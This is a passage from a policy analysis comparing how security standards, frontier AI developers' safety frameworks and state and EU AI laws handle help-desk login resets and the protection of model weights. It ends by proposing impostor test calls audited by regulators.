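| NIST SP 800-53 | Both | A procedure for lost login devices | None | Government or independent assessors; possible loss of approval |
| ISO 27001 | Replacement logins, in companion guidance | Identity check before issuing one | None | Certification body; loss of the certificate |
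| SOC 2 | General criteria for access | Controls the company describes | None | Accounting firm; a critical report |
| Anthropic's policy | No separate section | Safeguards against weight theft | Criminals, under ASL-3 | Outside reviewers of risk reports |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Not among its security controls | MFA and managed devices | Unspecified adversaries | Internal advisers, leadership and outside auditors |
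| Google DeepMind's framework | No rule for resets | A RAND security level for each capability | Those matched to the RAND level | Mainly the company |
| xAI's framework | No rule for resets | Security that prevents theft | Motivated non-state actors | Mainly the company |
| EU Code of Practice | Social engineering, by email | MFA, access reviews and a security goal | Set by each company, within a minimum | AI Office; fines |
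| California SB 53 | No rule for resets | Published practices for securing weights | Insiders and outsiders | Attorney general; up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | No rule for resets | Published safety framework | None specified | New state office; up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | No rule for resets | Independent audit from 2028 | None specified | Auditors and the state |

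California's SB 53 also allows penalties for developers that break their own published policies.

The AI policies and laws in the table mostly set goals for protecting weights, sometimes against a named class of attacker, and don't cover how an employee recovers a lost login. The general standards do cover replacement logins, but only NIST's identity guidelines describe in detail what proof of identity is sufficient, and private companies don't have to follow them. The EU and California rules concern the weights, so a developer could comply with both even if an impostor read about its training methods in the company chat.

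### Goals or procedures?

There are good reasons to set goals and let each company choose how to meet them. Specific procedures become outdated quickly. In 2023, the Cyber Safety Review Board suggested that phone companies check identity documents on video calls, but real-time deepfakes have since made that check weaker. Publishing a procedure also helps impostors, who already use their first calls to learn what a reset requires. Companies also differ, since a developer with most of its staff in one building can require in-person checks, while one with researchers on four continents can't.

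A company may also know better than a regulator which security measures are most worth paying for. A strict limit on how much data can leave the servers that store model weights helps against impostors, bribed employees and software flaws, while a better identity check at the help desk stops only impostors. A law requiring the identity check might draw attention away from the limit.

The first real test of an untested goal may be a theft, which the developer might not notice. Clorox had a written reset procedure, for example, but Cognizant's agents allegedly skipped it. SB 53 makes the problem slightly worse by holding developers to what they publish. A company that promised a callback before every reset would break the law each time an agent forgot. It would be much harder to catch the company breaking a vaguer promise, such as "strong access controls," so its lawyers would probably prefer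 that.

Testing whether the help desk stops impostors would meet most of the objections on both sides. A regulator or auditor could have testers call the help desk in the names of consenting employees and require the developer to fix whatever let them through, without prescribing or publishing a procedure. As calculated earlier, about 150 calls would probably expose a desk that wrongly grants 2% of fraudulent requests. Illinois's auditors could do this from 2028 if the rules for their work allow it. OpenAI's outside assessors already work inside the company on other questions.

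Agents at a small in-house desk would soon learn to recognize the people making test calls, and a desk that passes could still be fooled by a caller who has read the company's internal tickets. Testing would also take staff time, though far less than many of the measures these policies already include.

The developers may not object to stronger rules in principle. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to require frontier developers to secure the systems they control, and lists weak access controls among problems that have persisted for decades. A help desk that accepts a birth date as proof of identity is a clear example of weak access control.
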